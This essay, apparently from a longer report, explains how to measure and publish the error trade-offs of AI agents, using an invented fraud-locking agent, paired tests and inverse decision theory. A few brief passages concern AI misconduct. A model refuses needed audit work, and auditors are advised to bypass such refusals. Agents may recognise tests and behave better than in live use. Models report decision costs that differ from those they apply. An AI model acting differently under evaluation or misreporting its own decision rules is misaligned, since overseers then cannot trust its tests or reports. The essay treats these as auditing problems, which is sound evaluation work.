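*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the trade-off behind a detection threshold. The researchers gave four models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient was ill. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, or to defer the decision. They compared the probabilities with the decisions to estimate how heavily each model implicitly weighted missing an illness relative to diagnosing one in a healthy patient.

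They also asked the models what ratio they would use. The next table shows how often a model's decisions matched each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

Yamin and colleagues fitted the inferred costs to the models' own decisions, which gives those costs an advantage. Even so, 24% is worse than choosing at random among the three options. The models often exaggerated how much weight they gave to missed illnesses. Telling them which ratio to use usually moved their decisions in the right direction, but sometimes too little, too far or the wrong way.

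The study's method could separate two causes of a gap in diagnosis between groups of patients, though the study did not compare groups. If a model diagnosed men as ill at a probability of 20% and women only at 50%, it would be giving less weight to a missed illness in women. If it used the same cutoff for both but underestimated women's probability of illness, the cause would be poor calibration. Asking the model whether it valued men and women equally would not reveal either problem.

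We also cannot infer the preferences a model will express from its errors. The models Törnberg tested favoured Black applicants when a name indicated race, but rejected them more often when dialect indicated it. Models rate African lives highly in forced-choice tests, yet Abdullah and Orji found bias against speakers of Nigerian varieties of English. An agent that ranks Nigerian lives above European ones in a questionnaire could still reject a prospective tenant for writing in Nigerian Pidgin.

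## How to find and state hidden trade-offs in AI agents

Suppose a payment company uses an AI agent to lock accounts it suspects of fraud. The agent reads each account's payments and the customer's replies to security questions. The company has 10,000 honest customers, of whom 9,000 write English as a first language (group A) and 1,000 as a second language (group B). In one month the agent wrongly locks 90 accounts in group A, or 1%, and 40 in group B, or 4%. An honest customer in group B is therefore four times as likely to lose access, which the overall rate of 1.3% hides. Another 200 accounts belong to fraudsters, and the agent misses 50 of them.

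These figures are invented, but a team with a real agent could follow the same steps:

1. List the points where the agent acts on a judgement about a person.
2. Name who bears each kind of error.
3. Choose the groups to compare.
4. Measure the error rates of each group and run paired tests.
5. Calculate the implied cost ratio for each group.
6. Have a named person accept the result or order a change.
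7. Publish the figures and the decision.
8. Repeat the tests after every update.

### The agent's actions and the people they affect

Testers know which classes to check in a pedestrian detector because the list is fixed, but an agent can make up its own categories. It might call a customer "evasive" in its notes, although nobody defined that category, and later cite the note as a reason to lock the customer's account. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that its models should fill in the details of loosely specified tasks while keeping side effects under control. This means that no document will list every judgement an agent makes.

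The team can start from the agent's actions instead, because the software records them. This agent can lock an account, delay a payment, ask for identity documents, pass a case to another agent or close it. Each action treats someone as suspicious or honest. Requests for documents do less harm than locks, but they belong on the list because people in group B might have to prove their identity far more often.

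The list should also include any software that decides which accounts the agent sees. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of face identification, which works only on faces that another system has detected. A test that uses only detected faces leaves out everyone the detector missed. Similarly, if a filter sends the agent twice as many accounts from group B, a test of the agent alone would not measure part of the gap.

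A wrongful lock harms an honest customer, who may be unable to pay the rent. A missed fraud harms the people whom the fraudster cheats, and the company if it refunds them. The harm from a lock depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose staff restore accounts in group A after one day and accounts in group B after three, because they find group B's messages harder to follow. The average honest customer then loses 0.01 days of access a month in group A and 0.12 in group B. Honest customers in group B are four times as likely to be wrongly locked out, but on average they lose twelve times as much access.

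### Measuring the gap

Complaints, earlier research and the likely causes of error can suggest which groups to compare. Combinations of groups matter too. Barocas and colleagues describe the Gender Shades study, in which three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces did worse on darker-skinned women than on women or darker-skinned people overall.

However, testing many groups produces false leads. If a team compares 20 groups and none of the gaps is real, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible gaps, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis fixed in advance. The team could look for gaps across all 20 groups in last month's records, then test the two or three largest on new cases.

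The team needs about 420 honest customers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 4% at the 5% significance level, and the company has enough. Group B had 40 wrongful locks among 1,000 customers, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3% to 5.4%, well above the rate for group A.

The harder problem is finding out which locks were wrongful. If the company counts a lock as wrongful only when the customer appeals successfully, and half of the wrongly locked customers in group B never appeal, it will record 20 wrongful locks there instead of 40, and a rate of 2% instead of 4%. To avoid this, staff should investigate a random sample of locks, whether or not anyone complains. They should also investigate a random sample of the accounts that the agent cleared, because otherwise they will learn of a missed fraud only when a victim reports it.

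Barocas and colleagues note that outside evaluators may be more credible than the development team but can usually see only a system's inputs and outputs. The payment company's staff can read the agent's notes and test its parts separately. A sensible arrangement is for the team to run the tests and for an outsider to choose some of the cases and check the count.

### What a paired test adds

The two groups differ in more than their English. Customers in group B may send more money abroad, which can resemble fraud. To isolate the effect of the writing, the team runs a paired test. It takes 500 past cases of honest customers in group A and rewrites their messages as a second-language writer might phrase them, keeping the facts and payments the same, then runs the agent on both versions.

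| Agent's decision | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Locks neither version | 484 |
| Locks both versions | 4 |
| Locks only the second-language version | 11 |
| Locks only the original | 1 |

The agent locks 1% of the originals and 3% of the rewritten versions. If the wording made no difference, a split as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur by chance in fewer than one test in a hundred. The wording therefore seems to account for about two percentage points of the three-point gap between the groups, and differences in payments probably account for the rest.

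A test that records only yes or no can miss smaller effects. To make their driving tests repeatable, Yoldas and colleagues took each model's most probable answer. A model whose probability of stopping fell from 95% to 55% would still count as stopping. A team that can read these probabilities should compare them as well as the final decisions.

### Recovering the agent's cost ratio

The fraud agent has no threshold that an engineer could look up, but the engineer can use inverse decision theory to infer the costs that would justify its decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows when this is possible and how many decisions it takes. A decision-maker who minimises expected cost will lock an account once the probability of fraud passes some value c. An observer who knows the probability in each case can find c by seeing where the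 decisions switch. As with a detector's threshold, the implied cost ratio is (1 − c) ÷ c.

Obvious cases are useless for this purpose. If every account has either a 1% or a 99% probability of fraud, an agent that locks only the 99% ones could have its switching point anywhere in between. Borderline cases narrow it down. To estimate c to within a margin ε, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong, an observer needs about

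ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ s

decisions, where s is the share of cases whose probability lies within ε above c, with at least the same share within ε below it. Take a margin of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of being wrong. If one ordinary account in 1,000 lies that close to the switching point on each side, the observer needs about 3,700 decisions per group, more than group B can supply in a month. But the team can write its own cases for an agent, which nobody could do with a busy doctor's past patients. If a tenth of the written cases lie in each of the two bands, 37 are enough in theory.

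In practice the team needs more, because the formula assumes that the decision-maker applies c perfectly. Language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the team should repeat each case and look for the probability at which the agent locks half of the accounts. It might find this:

| Probability of fraud | Locked in group A | Locked in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 2% |
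| 20% | 3% | 50% |
| 35% | 15% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 80% | 98% | 100% |

The agent switches at 50% for group A, which implies a cost ratio of 1, and at 20% for group B, which implies a ratio of 4. It behaves as if stopping one fraudster were worth locking out four honest customers in group B but only one in group A. Laidlaw and Russell propose using such comparisons to test fairness, for example to see whether an emergency doctor weighs errors the same way for patients with and without insurance.

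Comparing the share of locks that were wrong in each group can mislead. Suppose the agent used a 50% cutoff for everyone, and most locked accounts in group A had a 95% probability of fraud while most in group B had 60%. About 5% of the locks in group A and 40% of those in group B would be wrong, even though the agent applied the same standard to both. The share of wrong locks depends on how many clear cases each group contains, so it can't be used to infer the cost ratio, which depends only on the borderline cases.

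Poor calibration can also produce a ratio of 4, so the ratio alone does not prove that the agent gives less weight to the interests of people in group B. If the team asks the agent for its estimates and it reports a 50% probability of fraud for group B accounts when the true probability is 20%, it is probably treating second-language phrasing as evidence of fraud. The estimates are only a clue, because the probability a model reports may differ from the one it uses to decide.

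The method also needs good estimates of the true probabilities, which Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge observers rarely know. It still works about as well when the decision-maker ignores part of the evidence, as long as the observer knows which part. If the observer has to work that out too, halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

### Three rules that choose different options

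The team now has four options. It can leave the agent alone, retrain it on all past cases with equal weight for each, set a separate cutoff for each group so that their wrongful lock rates match, or hide the customers' messages from the agent. Hiding the messages removes the effect of their wording but also some useful evidence.

| Option | Wrongful locks in A | Wrongful locks in B | Missed frauds | Total errors |
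|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90 (1.0%) | 40 (4.0%) | 50 | 180 |
| Retraining | 63 (0.7%) | 42 (4.2%) | 50 | 155 |
| Separate cutoffs | 270 (3.0%) | 30 (3.0%) | 40 | 340 |
| Hidden messages | 108 (1.2%) | 20 (2.0%) | 55 | 183 |

Each of three plausible rules puts a different option first:

| Rule | Best | Next | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest total errors | Retraining | No change | Hidden messages | Separate cutoffs |
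| Most equal lock rates | Separate cutoffs | Hidden messages | No change | Retraining |
| Lowest rate in the worst-off group | Hidden messages | Separate cutoffs | No change | Retraining |

Counting total errors favours retraining because group A is so large. Group A suffers 90 of the 130 wrongful locks, so cutting those by 30% outweighs a small increase in group B. Separate cutoffs equalise the rates mostly by tripling group A's, and they require the company to know and use each customer's group, which may be illegal discrimination. Hiding the messages halves the rate for group B but adds 18 wrongful locks in group A and 5 missed frauds.

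Counting total errors also gives a missed fraud the same weight as a wrongful lock. Separate cutoffs cause 195 more wrongful locks than retraining and prevent 10 frauds, so they do less total harm only if a missed fraud is more than 19.5 times as bad as a wrongful lock. Hiding the messages leads to more missed frauds and more wrongful locks than retraining, so it can be better only if a wrongful lock in group B counts more than one in group A. If a missed fraud is as bad as a wrongful lock in group A, hiding the messages is better once a lock in group B counts at least 2.3 times as much as one in group A.

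In this example, locks last three times as long in group B as in group A. Honest customers lose 189 days a month with retraining and 168 with the messages hidden. A manager who gives nobody priority could therefore still choose to hide the messages, though this may look like special treatment. The company could also get staff to restore accounts in group B as quickly as those in group A, and lost days would then no longer be a reason to hide the messages.

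### Building a rule into the system

Developers can train a system to prioritise the worst-off group. Ordinary training minimises the average error, whereas worst-group training minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest. For example, an adjustment might raise the wrongful lock rate from 1% to 1.2% in group A and lower it from 4% to 3% in group B. This would be worse under ordinary training, because the average would rise from 1.3% to 1.38%, but better under worst-group training, because the highest group rate would fall.

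The method needs group labels during training and does not account for groups that nobody labelled. It can also focus training on a group whose cases are hard to judge from the available information, making the agent worse for others with little gain. A large model can also memorise its training cases. Its training error is then close to zero in both groups, so the method has nothing to correct, even if the model still makes unequal errors on new customers. A company that rents a general model from a supplier may be unable to retrain it and has to change its instructions, inputs or cutoffs instead.

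Another approach is to write the weights into the part of the system that chooses what to do. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* does this for driving. For each path that the car could take, the planner estimates the risk to every road user it has detected and calculates a risk cost. The main terms are

w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average difference in risk between people + w₃ × greatest possible harm

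A further term gives less weight to risks that people create themselves, for instance by breaking traffic rules. The planner has a maximum acceptable risk, and it considers paths above that limit only if no others are available. All the principles had equal weight in the simulations, and the paper leaves the choice of weights to a social consensus among road users.

Anyone can read the weights in such a formula and argue about them, but weights that look reasonable can have bad results. For the fraud agent, the formula could add up the average wrongful lock rate, the gap between the groups and the highest group rate, each with a weight of 1, so that lower scores are better. Leaving the agent alone scores 1.3 + 3 + 4 = 8.3, and hiding the messages scores 1.28 + 0.8 + 2 = 4.08. If the company instead raised the rate for group A to 4%, the score would be 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. That is a better score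 than leaving the agent alone, although the change would lock out 270 more honest people and help nobody in group B. This is called levelling down, and it happens because the gap term falls whenever the gap narrows, even if the narrowing helps nobody. A maximum rate of 2.5% for every group avoids the problem, and hiding the messages is the only one of the four options that meets it.

### Recording and publishing the decision

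Someone with the authority to change the agent or switch it off should make the decision and sign it. In this company that could be the head of fraud operations. A vote by a large committee would make it harder to find out later who accepted a 4% rate and why.

A model card is a natural place to publish the result. Mitchell and colleagues proposed these short documents in 2019 to describe a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. The format also has a place for decision thresholds and the reasons for them. Medicine has a similar practice. Barocas and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age. An agent needs some additions, because its errors depend on its instructions and tools as well as on the model. The payment company's entry might look like this:

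| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Locking an account for suspected fraud |
| People harmed by errors | Honest customers by wrongful locks; victims of scams by missed frauds |
| Wrongful locks before the change | 1.0% in group A, 4.0% in group B |
| Wrongful locks after the change | 1.2% in group A, 2.0% in group B |
| Missed frauds | 50 of 200 before, 55 of 200 after |
| Implied cost ratio | 1 and 4 before, 1 in both groups after |
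| Upper limit | 2.5% wrongful locks in any group |
| Reason | The old agent treated second-language phrasing as a sign of fraud |
| Responsible person | Head of fraud operations |
| Next check | After any change to the model, instructions or tools, and at least every six months |

The next check will be harder than the first because confirming a gap between 1.2% and 2% takes about 3,900 honest customers per group, and group B has only 1,000. The company could pool several months of records, though repeated observations of the same people provide less information than observations of new people. It can also rerun the 500 pairs after each update, which costs little. It should keep some of the pairs secret from developers so that they cannot tune the agent to pass those particular cases.

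### Error costs in published behaviour specifications

Some AI companies publish specifications of how their models should behave, and these could also state how bad each kind of error is. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announces a version organised around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking foreseeable consequences into account. A fraud agent could follow this principle and still accept one, four or twenty wrongful locks for each fraud it prevents. An earlier version, OpenAI (2025), recommended limiting side effects, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide. These measures reduce the damage from errors without specifying how to weigh one kind against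 another.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes some tasks as so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one in a thousand, or one in a million, of the people asking would do harm. If one in a thousand is read as the threshold for refusing, it implies that helping a dangerous person is 999 times as bad as refusing an honest one. But the passage concerns extreme cases, and it does not limit how much more often one group may be wrongly refused than another.

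A general specification cannot contain a ratio for every job an agent might do. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries and developers direct their own applications within them. The ratio for fraud locks therefore belongs in the payment company's instructions to its agent. A specification could still require developers to state such a ratio whenever an agent can restrict people's money, work or movement. The field is young enough to adopt this requirement. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists on writing specifications.

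The people who most need protection are often not the ones giving instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that OpenAI now lets users explicitly override its principle on controlling side effects. He regrets the change, though he also reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. A customer whose account an agent locks has no say in the agent's instructions, so the agent's operator should not be able to quietly remove an error limit for customers.

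Models do not always follow written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how they should behave and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not fully reflect the October 2026 version of its model guidelines, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The models in Yamin and colleagues' medical study did not reliably follow the cost ratio they were given, so if the payment company tells its agent to use a ratio of 1 for everyone, it still has to run the borderline cases to see which ratio the agent applies.

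### Repeated decisions, unknown groups and recognised tests

An agent may judge the same person many times. If the fraud agent reviews every account monthly and its errors are independent, an honest customer's chance of at least one wrongful lock in a year is about 11% in group A and 39% in group B, so a monthly gap of 3 percentage points becomes a yearly gap of 27. If the errors recur for the same people, fewer customers are wrongly locked out, but some of them lose access repeatedly. The agent's notes can cause this, since it may treat a false suspicion from January as evidence in February. The team should therefore follow customers over time and test the agent with and without its old notes.

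Companies often don't know who belongs to which group. The payment company might guess from a customer's writing, using a classifier that is wrong about 10% of each group. It would then label 900 customers from group A and 900 from group B as second-language writers, and measure a wrongful lock rate of 2.5% for them and 1.04% for everyone else. The measured gap would be about 1.5 points instead of 3. The statistical test by Lafargue and colleagues allows for known labelling errors, and their results show why one correction for everyone is not enough. Their classifier's predictions of one skin type were right 93% of the time for men but only 85% for women. The problem is worse if the classifier and the agent react to the same unusual phrases. The customers most likely to be wrongly locked out would then also be the ones labelled as second-language writers, and the measured gap could be too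 large.

Asking customers is more accurate but raises privacy concerns, especially about ethnicity, health or religion. The company could invite volunteers, or have an independent body hold the labels and return only the totals for each group. Volunteers may differ from other customers, though, and totals for very small groups can reveal individuals. Paired tests avoid much of this difficulty because the team writes the characteristic into the case and needs no personal data. GPT-4o's refusal to discuss people's characteristics blocked a test, and Yoldas and colleagues conclude that auditors may have to bypass such refusals. A developer can make this possible by giving auditors controlled access to a version that does not refuse but otherwise behaves the same.

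Unlike a detector, an agent might recognise a test and behave more carefully than usual. Mowshowitz quotes a passage of the new OpenAI specification under which models should treat side effects as real even if the task looks like an evaluation. The payment company should check whether its agent does so. It can replay real cases with their original formatting, dates and spelling mistakes, and compare the results with live records. If the agent locks 1% of each group in the test but staff find that 4% of honest customers in group B lost access that month, either the test cases are unrepresentative or the agent treats them differently. Either way, the company should trust the live figure.

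### The objection to putting a price on harm

A company lawyer might advise against writing these trade-offs down. A document stating that one prevented fraud is worth four wrongful account locks would look terrible in court if a customer had lost her home, and the equivalent document for a car would be about injured children. The four-to-one ratio might also be falsely precise, because nobody can measure how much worse it is to lose savings to a scam than to lose access to them for three days.

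A company that cannot justify a precise figure for how much worse one error is than another can state a range and check whether its decision changes within that range. In the fraud example, separate cutoffs do less total harm than retraining only if a missed fraud is more than 19.5 times as bad as a wrongful lock. Managers who disagree about whether the right figure is 2 or 10 can therefore still agree to reject separate cutoffs on grounds of total harm. If the decision changes within the range, the company knows which value judgement the decision depends on and can discuss it with the people affected. Leaving the figure out does not make the agent neutral, because it will still lock some accounts and clear others.

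A written ratio can hurt a company in court even when the ratio is sensible. But the agent's decisions already imply a ratio, and an opposing expert could estimate it from the company's records. The company would then have to explain a trade-off it had never examined. A dated record showing that the company found a 4% rate, halved it and gave its reasons is easier to defend than having no record. Such a record does not excuse an unreasonable ratio, and it should not. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by requiring every company to keep these records, so that careful companies are not the only ones with documents to hand over in a lawsuit.

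Publication can also help fraudsters if it reveals which signals trigger a lock. The company can keep those signals confidential, let an independent auditor examine them, and still publish error rates, cost ratios and limits for each group.
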